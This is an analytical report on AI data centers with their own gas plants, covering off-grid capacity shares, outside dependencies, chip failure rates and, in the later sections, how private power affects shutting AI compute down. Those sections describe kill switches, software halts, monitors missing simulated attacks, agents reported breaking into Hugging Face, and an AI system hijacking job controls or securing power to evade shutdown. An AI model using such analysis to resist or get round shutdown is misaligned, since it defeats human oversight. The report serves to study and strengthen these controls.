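A plant may also supply only part of its campus's power. Abilene's turbines can supply at most 360 MW, so counting the whole 1.2 GW campus as privately powered would overstate its contribution more than threefold. Meta's Prometheus campus has 676 MW of IT power, or roughly 810 MW with cooling at the ratio Epoch AI uses for large technology companies. The 200 MW southern New Albany plant would supply about a quarter of that.

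On-site generating equipment may not work with the grid switched off. The public grid's many spinning generators steady its frequency and feed a surge of current into any short circuit, which lets breakers detect the fault and isolate it. An isolated campus must do both itself. Holbrook and colleagues put the surge from engines and turbines at five to ten times their rated current, against 1.2 to 2 times for batteries and fuel cells, which can be too little to trip a conventional breaker. Running without the grid is therefore easier with gas turbines than with fuel cells, but the controls still have to be set up for it, because generators that normally follow the grid's frequency may shut down when the grid disappears.

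Some data centers that import no electricity are also tied to the grid, because the plant beside them exports spare electricity and the whole site shares the grid's frequency. The owner would need breakers and controls that could disconnect the site without shutting it down. Restarting is less of a problem for at least some engines. Thomas notes that Caterpillar's can start without outside electricity and reach full load within seconds.

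### Three results

We can roughly discount for all this using the operating sites in the table, which total about 2.7 GW if Meta's southern plant is running and Novva's plant is as big as its campus. Colossus 2 and Meta's southern plant, the two at frontier AI sites with no grid supply, account for 66 percent of that total. Adding the turbines at Abilene and Colossus 1, which could probably power part of their campuses on their own, raises the share to 89 percent. The midpoint is 77 percent.

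| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity in operation | 2.7 GW | 4.0 GW | 4.9 GW |
| Share that is firm | 67% | 75% | 90% |
| Firm output | 1.8 GW | 3.0 GW | 4.4 GW |
| Share at AI campuses that could run alone | 66% | 77% | 89% |
| Usable without the grid | 1.2 GW | 2.3 GW | 3.9 GW |
| Share of 20.4 GW | 6% | 11% | 19% |

The low case uses only the units Cleanview attributes to the top five makers. The central case uses Thomas's October statement, and the high case uses the November total.

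Holbrook and colleagues expect private plants to power about 3 GW of IT capacity in the United States by the end of 2026, or 3.9 GW with cooling, which matches the high case. However, their figure covers data centers that use private power, and some of these may still depend on the grid for stability or for part of their load.

The central and high cases also assume that the plants outside the table resemble those in it. If many of the outside plants serve smaller data centers that Epoch AI doesn't cover, both results are too high. Errors in the denominator could make the results too high or too low. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an estimate for a single site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

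Epoch AI raised its estimate of Colossus 2's IT power from 946 MW in early November to 1,246 MW later that month. With cooling, the higher figure implies a maximum load of 1,500 to 1,740 MW, slightly more than the temporary turbines could produce with every unit running. Some of the permanent turbines may have started, or the chips may be running below their maximum. Epoch AI says average draw at these data centers is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. The private plants' 2.3 GW of firm output would be 14 to 19 percent of the data centers' actual consumption, provided the campuses with those plants still used all of it.

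The share of computing may be a little higher than the share of power, because the campuses with private plants mostly have recent Nvidia chips. Per megawatt of IT power, Colossus 2 does about 1.5 times as much computing as the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Anthropic's models on Amazon's own chips.

The share of all AI computing is much lower. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September that the sites then in its database held 44 percent of the world's AI compute. If the same share applied to power, the world total would be about 46 GW, and the 2.3 GW in the central case would be 5 percent of it. The low and high cases give 3 and 8 percent. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* had put global AI power capacity at about 30 GW for the last quarter of 2025. That figure is the rated power of all AI chips sold, including those still in warehouses, multiplied by 2.5 to allow for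 servers, networking and cooling.

All of these shares depend heavily on xAI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* reported in August that the company still accounted for most of the private generation then online. If a judge closed the Southaven turbines and nothing replaced them, the central estimate would fall from 11 to about 6 percent.

### Own power now, grid later

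Many of these plants are meant to be the main supply only temporarily. Thomas calls "behind the meter now, grid later" the most striking pattern in his survey. Meta's data center in El Paso will have no grid connection for its first five years and will run on 813 small gas generators totaling 366 MW. After that, the local utility will probably seek approval to connect the generators to its system. At Bowling Green, Meta has a ten-year contract for an islanded plant, but the site is within a few hundred feet of a large utility substation, and Meta has promised to pay for new grid equipment. Thomas reports that Amazon also plans to start with on-site power at GW Ranch and use the grid later.

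Reliability is part of the reason off-grid projects seek a later grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that expect their downtime to fall by a factor of ten once they connect. The on-site turbines can then become the backup, as they did at Colossus 1.

When a campus that generates its own power later connects to the grid, anyone who wants to be able to stop its computing regains less control than it appears, because the campus usually keeps its own plant. If the utility disconnected the campus, the owner could restart the gas turbines, unless they had been sold or their permits had lapsed.

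Temporary private power can also become permanent. xAI is replacing its trailer-mounted turbines with 41 fixed ones. *MIT Technology Review* quotes Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF warning of "fossil fuel lock-in," since an owner who has paid for a gas plant has a reason to keep using it. Even temporary generation that lasts only five years would be in use through several generations of AI models.

The Monarch campus in West Virginia and the Joule campus in Utah are due to operate entirely off-grid. Google's Goodnight campus will be only partly off-grid. Documents obtained by Cleanview show that a 933 MW gas plant would supply two of its buildings without connecting to the grid.

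In July, the infrastructure risk firm Occam Edge counted 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, where on-site power is the main supply. Cleanview's count at the time was 59 data centers and about 90 GW. Occam Edge's narrower definition, which excludes data centers that have on-site power but don't mainly depend on it, kept only about an eighth of that capacity. The definition may be too narrow. Project Jupiter, Stargate Frontier, the first phase of Monarch and Joule's first equipment order add up to 11 GW, so Occam Edge must have left out at least one of them or counted only part of their capacity.

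### The end of 2027

In June, Thomas projected that operating capacity would reach 5 GW by the end of 2027 if delays were widespread, and 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant kept to its schedule. If the November count is right, the industry has almost reached the lower figure a year early.

If a quarter of the 15.8 GW under construction is finished by then, the total would reach about 9 GW. Stargate Frontier, Meta's three unfinished plants and the second phase of EdgeConneX's New Albany campus would supply nearly all of that increase. Finishing half would bring the total to about 13 GW, but would also require Crusoe's fuel cells in Wyoming, its extra turbines for Abilene or elsewhere, the Goodnight plant and Microsoft's share of Monarch to be ready on time.

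Delays so far make the middle of the range more likely. Thomas had hoped for the first buildings at Project Jupiter by mid-2027, but Holbrook and colleagues now expect the first gas in April or May and full output only in mid-2028. The campus may also need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which release stored electricity in a burst, to help the fuel cells follow the chips' demand. The largest existing installation that Holbrook and colleagues cite is 58 MW. They also estimate that data center construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Day and Chediak report that Governor Greg Abbott has announced a pause in data center approvals in Texas, which has more than a third of the planned gas plants.

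Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that half of all proposed data centers above 100 MW will be built and that half of those will reach their planned power, so the industry will use 25 percent of the planned total. That figure is probably too low even on the paper's own assumptions, because a campus that falls short of its plan still uses some power. Projects already under construction should also use a larger share of their planned power than the average proposal, though many will finish after 2027.

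AI data centers on the grid are growing quickly too. The record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If the combined capacity of large AI data centers only doubles by the end of 2027, it will reach about 41 GW. Nine gigawatts of private plants would then support 6 GW, or about 15 percent, if three-quarters of the plants' capacity is firm and 89 percent of the firm capacity can run without the grid. The share would be 20 percent if AI capacity grew by only 50 percent. Thomas's range of 5 to 13 GW for private plants gives a share of 5 to 25 percent under the low and high assumptions used for 2026.

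The share will probably be higher among the largest campuses. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's data have a combined 9.1 GW of IT power. Two of them, Project Jupiter and Colossus 2, account for 36 percent of that, and both are being built around private power plants.

### What would settle the figure

Most of these assumptions would be unnecessary if each campus reported how much electricity its own plant and the grid each supply every month, and the largest load it has carried while disconnected from the grid. Cleanview's tracker lists firm output only where a developer or permit discloses it. The main federal survey of power plants has traditionally covered only those connected to the grid, which leaves out the off-grid campuses that matter most here. A test with the grid disconnected would be especially informative at Abilene and Colossus 1, where the turbines and the grid can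 both supply the chips and no public record shows how much computing could continue without the grid.

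## What a campus with its own power still needs from outside

A campus that has all the electricity it needs, with its gas, turbine parts or reactor fuel already secured, still depends on outsiders for network links, water, spare parts, software and income. The table ranks these by how soon their loss would affect the computing. The times and stocks are rough estimates, because operators rarely publish the actual figures.

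| What stops arriving | When computing suffers | Usual stock on site | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network links | Seconds for customers; a training run on one campus can continue | None, but usually two or more routes | A few fiber companies |
| Cooling water | Hours to days with evaporative cooling; little effect with a closed loop | Half a day to a few days | Usually one local utility |
| Water treatment chemicals | Weeks | Weeks | Many |
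| Money from customers | Months | Cash and credit | Often a single tenant |
| Software updates and licenses | Months to years | Licenses often last a year or more | Equipment makers; much of the rest is open source |
| Coolant, pumps and filters | Months to years | Spare pumps and months of filters | Several |
| Optical parts and switches | Months to years | A few percent of those in use | Few for switch chips, more for optics |
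| Chips and their memory | Years | 5 percent or more | One dominant manufacturer, three memory makers |

### Cutting the network

A network failure takes effect immediately. On September 1, 2026, an engineer servicing Google Cloud equipment disconnected optical cables and isolated part of a zone in the central United States for about four hours, according to ServerNews' *RTFM-ошибка гиперскейл-уровня* (2026). Multiple fiber routes don't always prevent an outage. Pingoru's *TeraSwitch incident* (2026) records simultaneous cuts on separate routes that took a whole Amsterdam site offline for about 80 minutes.

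In a network outage, customers lose service but the chips can keep running. webhosting.today's *What Google's Status Update Confirmed* (2026) reports that a fire at a Google network node in Delhi slowed connections for users in several Indian cities while the computing continued.

A training run on a single campus can continue too, since it doesn't need live internet access. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI stopped giving its frontier models internet access during training after a series of incidents. The models now use a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Training text takes up little space. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which at roughly four bytes each would fit on a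 few large hard drives.

Some training runs span several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Meta developed for this. Each group of several thousand chips trains its own copy of the model, and the groups regularly combine their results. If one group fails, the others continue. Cutting the fiber to one building might therefore shrink such a run without stopping it.

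A satellite link would also make it difficult to cut off all of a model's users. A terminal that uploads 20 megabits a second could send about 600 replies every second, each 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long. That is a small fraction of what a large campus can produce, but enough to keep serving a few important users.

### Losing cooling

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. A rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips draws 190 to 230 kW, according to Mughees and colleagues. If 100 liters of water circulated through a 200 kW rack without releasing heat, the water would warm by 20°C in about 40 seconds. The chips would soon slow down and then shut down automatically. A larger loop or a tank of chilled water would add some minutes.

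CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that a cooling failure overheated an Amazon data center in northern Virginia in May 2026 and disrupted cloud services. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* describes a cooling failure near Chicago that halted trading at the exchange company CME Group for more than ten hours. A water shortage would usually take effect more slowly than these equipment failures, because tanks and cooling towers hold some water.

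The US Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes the usual evaporative system. One loop of water carries heat to a chiller, and another carries it to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and removes the heat. Removing 100 MW of heat this way evaporates about 940,000 gallons a day. Danelski, of the University of California, Riverside, reports that a large data center can take more than a million gallons on a hot day.

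A 1 GW campus would evaporate enough water each day to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools. Trucking in that much water would take more than one 6,000-gallon tanker a minute. Most data centers get their water from local mains, according to the University of Georgia, so a single utility could often cut off the supply.

Stargate Abilene and many other new AI campuses recirculate coolant in a closed loop and use outdoor air to remove the heat. This takes more electricity, but it leaves the water utility with little control over the computing.

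Evaporative cooling systems also need chemicals to control mineral deposits, corrosion and bacteria. Without treatment, deposits and bacterial growth would gradually clog the equipment. A recent Legionnaires' disease outbreak has also renewed attention to the health risks of cooling towers, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. But many companies sell the chemicals, and an owner could control bacteria with ordinary bleach, so an embargo on them would be hard to enforce.

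Closed cooling loops also need upkeep. Coolant flows over the chips through very narrow channels, so technicians have to filter it and maintain its anti-corrosion additives. Pump seals and bearings wear out over several years. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* lists cooling units among the equipment that AI's power swings can wear out early. With regular service, though, cooling rarely interrupts training. It caused 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified on a job with about 32,000 chips.

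### Money and software

An operator that lost its customers could keep running for some time, because its chips are already in place and fuel is cheap. At $4 per thousand cubic feet, gas for a 1 GW campus would cost about $0.9 million a day, or roughly 3 percent of its revenue at Thomas's rate. Debt and rent cost much more, but lenders usually take months to seize a property. A campus with one tenant is at greater risk than one with many, because a single canceled contract could end all its income.

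Withholding software support is also a slow way to control a campus. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the *firmware* (the software built into a device) of network cards at Meta. Several servers shared each card, and a fault in one server could make all of them unreachable. The problem affected more than 1,500 racks, and the manufacturer took 52 weeks to deliver a fix, but Meta's wider fleet kept working.

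Meta now makes its own network card and can deploy a firmware fix across its fleet in about five weeks. A program that had to check its license online could stop working sooner, but Linux and PyTorch, the open-source software behind much AI training, have no such check.

### How often chips fail

The best-known failure data come from Meta's training of Llama 3, which the company described in 2024. Data Center Dynamics reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Faulty chips caused 148 of these, and the high-bandwidth memory packaged with the chips caused another 72. Tom's Hardware extrapolated from these figures to an annual failure rate of about 9 percent:

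(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1 percent

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a higher rate, one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 17.5 percent a year. That matches the rate for all 419 interruptions, including those caused by other equipment or software.

Neither rate measures how many chips failed permanently, because a restart often fixes the fault. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a smaller study of 256 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), from the Korean company Lablup, reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200 chips. Error codes identified ten of the failures as chip faults, and the standard response to all ten was a restart, reset or reboot.

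Permanent losses can be much rarer. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand Nvidia chips, but only one of those chips, five ordinary processors and two network cards were replaced. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites the Titan supercomputer, where more than 95 percent of the best-cooled chips lasted at least three years.

Both examples involve older chips, and newer ones may be less durable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as the earlier A100s. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM for hardware that includes more than the chips, with many cases needing repair by the manufacturer. A permanent loss of 9 percent of chips a year is therefore probably too high for a well-run campus, but useful as a cautious assumption.

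### What happens without replacements

At that rate, a campus with 100,000 chips would lose about 25 a day at first. If nobody replaced them and nothing else failed, the number still working after *t* years would be:

working chips = 100,000 × 0.91^t

About 75,000 chips would remain after three years, and half would be gone after a little over seven. If only 2 percent failed each year, losing half would take 34 years, though the failure rate would probably rise as the chips aged.

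Spares would postpone the decline. Lablup's cluster kept 3 of its 63 servers, about 5 percent, in reserve. Cui (2025) estimated in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to absorb chip failures. At a 9 percent annual loss, a 5 percent reserve would last about seven months and a 20 percent reserve more than two years.

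Failures in other parts would stop most of the computing sooner, because each of those parts supports many chips. Suppose every rack depends on five shared parts, such as a pump, a power unit and a switch, and each part has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year. With no backups or replacements, half the racks would be down after 2.7 years, although more than three-quarters of the chips would still work. Real racks have backups for some of these parts, and technicians could combine working parts from broken racks.

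Network equipment is another weak point. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that network cards and optical parts caused 15.8 percent of training failures at Alibaba. Each optical link needs *transceivers*, small devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and rack switches at Alibaba failed each month. On a campus with 100,000 such links, about two would fail each day at that rate.

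A training run can work around many network faults. During an OpenAI run on 50,000 chips, a faulty transceiver on a switch repeatedly broke four links. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) reports that training slowed by about 25 percent for a minute and then recovered. OpenAI gives low priority to repairing links that briefly drop out.

Some newer designs build the optics into the same package as the chip. Technicians can't replace these optics separately, so the designers include spare channels. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) projects fewer than 10 failures per billion hours for a link with 15 percent spares. If the links prove that reliable, a campus will need fewer optical parts, but it might have to replace a whole chip package if a link runs out of spares.

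### Why a campus can't make its own chips

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips with specialized software, mostly from three suppliers. A factory then prints each design onto silicon wafers in layers. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs roughly $200 million.

TSMC, based in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips. Processing a wafer takes months and hundreds of steps. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. In the final stage, called *advanced packaging*, a factory joins the processor and memory close enough together that data can move between them at very high speed. TSMC does much of this work too.

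A campus with its own chip factory, costing perhaps $20 billion, would still need lithography machines, memory, ultra-pure chemicals and repairs from outside. No single country makes everything in the chip supply chain.

A campus needs few replacement chips to stay at its current size. Our example would use up to 9,000 a year, while the industry sells millions. The owner could stockpile that many, buy them second-hand or perhaps smuggle them. Doubling the campus would take 100,000 new chips at once, which would be much harder to get without the manufacturers' cooperation.

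Controls on chip sales are therefore better at limiting growth than at stopping computing already under way. If the largest AI data center keeps doubling in capacity every ten months, a campus that matches it today but gets no new chips will have about a twelfth of the largest center's capacity in three years. The owner might no longer be able to train a frontier model, but could still run existing ones.

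Estimates of how quickly chips lose value partly reflect this difference. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) cites an investor who thinks AI hardware can become worthless in as little as three years. The research firm Alpine Macro, quoted by Fortune (2025), counters that older chips are still useful for answering users' questions, and that better software can make Nvidia's A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Goedecke adds that a company short of money could keep using old chips profitably even if richer competitors had replaced theirs. A campus that couldn't get new chips because of an embargo would be in much the same position.

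### What automation could take over

Software already does much of the fault-finding. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. Faults that corrupt a calculation without stopping it are harder to find. Engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by such faults to seven machines, and some investigations took days.

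Automatic recovery has also helped, though the evidence is limited. At Lablup's cluster, automatic restarts resumed training in 4 of 12 cases (33 percent), compared with 12.5 percent for manual recovery, and median downtime was 1.9 hours instead of 3.3. On the same type of server, the manufacturer's network cards needed 2.3 times as many hardware swaps as Meta's new ones, but much of Meta's improvement came from better hardware design.

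These systems reduce the need for engineers and outside software support, though someone still has to replace a broken pump or chip. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates how many hours robots would need for such repairs in space, but it is a design study, and its robots would still depend on regular deliveries of replacement parts.

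## Does private power protect AI compute or put it beyond control?

A campus can run for months without new chips or spare parts, so anyone who needs to stop its computing within a day has to halt the software, cut the power or enter the site. Private power matters most when the operator refuses to stop or has lost control of its own systems, because an operator that is willing and able to stop its own model doesn't need a utility's help.

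### A switch outside the company

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, argues that humanity should build an "Off Switch" before it needs one. This would combine the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt AI development. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centers or restricting computing at the level of a whole site. They consider both on-chip controls and software for monitoring AI jobs far less mature.

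Cutting grid power is a good way to shut down a data center because the utility's equipment is separate from the AI company's. If an intruder or an AI system has taken over the tools that start and stop jobs, the utility can still open its breaker to cut the power. Dependence on outside power may also help people notice early that an AI system is trying to avoid shutdown, because the system would have to secure electricity, fuel and repair crews as well as chips, and each extra step would give them another chance to detect it.

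When a data center campus has its own power plant, one operator controls both the chips and their electricity, and both may be on the same computer network. Anyone who wants a party outside the company to be able to cut the power therefore has good reason to want emergency shutdown rules that cover private generators as well as grid connections.

The weakness in this argument is that cutting grid power was often already a poor way to shut down a data center, because many have diesel generators that can run them for a day or two. A private gas plant can keep the chips running for as long as it receives gas.

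### Power that survives an attack

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and Russian missiles have since done far more damage to the country's grid. A campus with its own generators could keep running through either kind of attack on the grid. This ability becomes more valuable as hospitals, companies and armed forces come to depend on AI.

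The US military already plans for power outages at its bases. Federal law requires that, by 2030, energy for their critical missions be available 99.9 percent of the time, which allows less than nine hours of outage a year. The Army wants its bases to be able to sustain those missions for 14 days without outside energy or water, and it has disconnected several bases from the grid to see what kept running. These rules don't cover commercial data centers, but the same reasoning applies to any that do important defense work.

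In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, a US research organization, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue more broadly that the country should make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient to avoid a strategic disaster. They also want to give decision-makers as many long-term options as possible. Resilience can make one of those options, shutting AI down, harder.

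Private power can't protect data centers from drone or missile attacks, as the 2026 Iran war showed. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's UAE region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon says its data centers have redundant power, water and network connections. Chan (2026) points out in *Iran's revenge* that their guards and fences are meant to keep out intruders and offer no defense against missiles.

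Private power would have made little difference, because the drones hit the data centers themselves. A power plant next door would have been another target. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that Amazon generally sets up its services so that other data centers can take over when one fails. In a war, a distant second site is probably more useful than a second source of power. Private power helps more against an attacker who can reach the grid but not the campus.

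Off-grid campuses are also less reliable in peacetime, since some developers plan for more than three days of outage a year. The most resilient campus has both a private plant and a grid connection, each able to carry the full load. It is also one of the hardest to shut down, because the generators that would keep it running during an attack on the grid would also keep it running if the utility were ordered to cut its power.

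### Halting the software

Cutting power may never have been the main way to stop AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs on many, so "There's no single plug to pull." AI companies rely mainly on software to stop a model.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one such system, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system covers research jobs in which a model produces output, including training by trial and error, testing and data processing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model under study. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from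 the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and blocks the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. In that time, a thousand AI agents each writing 100 tokens a second could produce 3.5 million tokens. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown procedures.

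OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of defense, including isolating models during research. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

A fast halt is useful only if somebody notices the problem. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

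| Method | Time to take effect | What it stops | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software halt | Up to 35 seconds at OpenAI | One research job or many | A willing company and working software |
| Grid cut-off | Minutes without backup generators; days with them | Whatever the site can't power itself | The utility's equipment |
| Closing the gas line | About an hour without stored fuel | Generators that use that gas | The pipeline company |
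| Manual disconnect on-site | Minutes once someone reaches it | Every chip on that circuit | Access to the site and someone who knows the equipment |

In most emergencies the software halt is the best first choice. It can stop one job while the rest of the campus keeps working, and it is less likely to destroy records that investigators need. Cutting the power is mainly useful when the company can't or won't use its software.

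Another proposal would let outsiders shut down AI chips regardless of their power source. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid license, which the issuer could withdraw to stop them. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but need stronger protection against tampering. It would probably also take effect slowly, because campuses would still be full of older chips that lacked it.

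### What a private plant exposes

Private power can also create new ways to intervene. For example, closing Project Jupiter's pipeline would stop nearly all computing at the site within about an hour, unless the site had a large fuel store. A grid-connected campus with enough diesel backup could run much longer after its utility cut off its power.

Shutting down an off-grid campus is also safer for its neighbors. When a gigawatt of demand suddenly disappears from the public grid, the grid operator has to rebalance the system to avoid disturbing other customers. When an off-grid campus shuts down, only its own generators have to adjust.

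The people who run the plant are another point of control, but mainly at reactors. The gas-engine plants that developers are building need so few workers that a walkout would rarely shut them down.

A power plant also makes a campus easier to find. Large data centers are already hard to hide, as Chapple told Chan. A 1 GW campus turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and an on-site gas plant adds its own waste heat. If the turbines were as efficient as the one at NYDIG's North Dakota site, the campus and its plant together would release almost 3 GW of heat.

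However, people can find a power plant without knowing what its electricity is for. Outsiders found xAI's turbines in Southaven from the air but miscounted them, and they could not have learned from any photograph which AI models the turbines were powering.

These points of control also weaken if the owner adds a second pipeline, a fuel tank or solar panels, which owners have commercial reasons to do.

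### Four emergencies

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) tested how officials might respond to an AI emergency. Starting in spring 2025, four groups totaling about 50 people took part in the same two-hour exercise. Roughly a third were current or former US officials, and most of the others were policy analysts. Participants played presidential advisers facing a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

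The participants thought it was worth isolating data centers that might be compromised, whoever was behind the attack. But they had no list of which infrastructure to disconnect first, and they doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown. Much of their discussion was about robots, vehicles and utilities, but the same gaps would hamper a response at AI campuses.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for a simple shutdown to work. People must recognize the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a worse hazard. How much private power interferes with this depends on the operator:

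| Situation | What a grid cut-off adds | What private power removes |
|---|---|---|
| The operator cooperates | A backup if the software halt fails | Very little |
| The operator refuses | A way to stop some or all of the computing from outside the site | That way of stopping it, unless officials can cut off the fuel |
| The operator has lost control | A switch on a separate company's systems | That separate switch |
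| The model also runs elsewhere | A way to stop part of the computing | A single organization that can cut off many sites |

A cooperating operator can halt the software, then shut down the chips and, if it has its own power plant, stop the generators. The main drawback of private power is that outsiders have no utility meter to confirm that the campus has stopped. A pipeline company's gas meter could provide that evidence instead, since a 1 GW gas-fired campus would normally use more than 200 million cubic feet of gas a day.

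If the operator refuses to shut down, the effect of cutting off grid power depends on the site. It would stop much of the computing at Stargate Abilene but none at xAI's Colossus 2, which has no known grid supply. To stop Colossus 2, officials would have to enter the site or close a gas line, which the law mostly allows only for reasons unrelated to AI.

Generators offer little protection once officials are inside a data center, because officials can shut those off too. After a strike in the UAE started a fire, the fire department cut off power to an Amazon facility and its generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon was working with the authorities, so this doesn't show whether police could do the same if an owner resisted.

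An independent switch is most valuable when the operator has lost control of its systems. Suppose a software halt fails one time in ten, and so does a power cut. If the failures are independent, both methods will fail together one time in a hundred. If one intrusion can disable both, they may fail together as often as one time in ten. A private plant whose controls share a network with the data center could therefore remove much of the benefit of having two methods.

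The operator's staff would still want to stop the computing, and they could do much of that by hand by pressing a turbine's emergency stop, closing its fuel valve or opening the main breakers. Stopping hundreds of small engines one at a time would be slow, so staff at a plant with that many would need to know where to shut off the gas to all of them. The most worrying arrangement is a highly automated plant with nobody on-site, because staff might have to drive for hours to reach the valve.

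### When the model also runs elsewhere

Cutting power to one campus can't stop a copy of the model running at another, so a shutdown is more likely to fail with each additional site. If officials have a 99 percent chance of stopping each of ten sites, and the outcomes are independent, they have about a 90 percent chance of stopping all ten. If the chance per site is 90 percent, the chance of stopping all ten falls to about 35 percent.

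Private power makes AI compute harder to control because no single grid operator can reach every site. Under its emergency procedure, the grid operator PJM can send an instruction through utilities to many data centers at once. Officials would have to contact each off-grid campus, or its fuel supplier, separately. Most large AI data centers still depend on the grid, since private plants could supply only about 11 percent of the data centers' capacity.

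If an AI system had spread to unknown computers around the world, the available responses would be far more destructive. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and none looked reliable.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, buildings might shield many of the computers inside, while the damage to power lines could be enormous. Other nuclear powers might mistake the operation for an attack and retaliate.

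A global internet shutdown would be less violent but probably incomplete. Networks exchange traffic at more than a thousand sites around the world. A handful carry a disproportionate share, but traffic could still take other routes, including satellites, private networks and many of the more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disrupting the internet would also impede hospitals, banks, emergency services and the people trying to deal with the AI. Vermeer also considered specialized AI programs that would compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. These would do less direct damage, but nobody knows whether they would work, and people could lose control of them too.

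Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, but notes that if officials could identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than using nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to prepare for local shutdowns, and also not to count on them after an AI system has spread, when they are less useful.

### A disconnect between the chips and every power source

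A shutdown switch at the grid connection may not stop the chips, because cutting grid power may start the generators. A better design would put a manual disconnect between the chips and every source of electricity, including the private plant, the diesel generators and the batteries. Fire alarms, lighting and safety equipment would need a separate circuit. The disconnect would work equally well on and off the grid, so an owner could keep the protection that private power provides without making the chips harder to stop.

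*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* proposes remote kill switches for whole data centers, held by several parties, including developers, board members and political leaders. Any one of them could threaten to shut down a company that ignored safety concerns. A remote switch would be fast, but hackers or the AI itself could attack it. A manual switch is safer from intrusion but useless if nobody can reach it, so the campus would need trained staff on-site around the clock.

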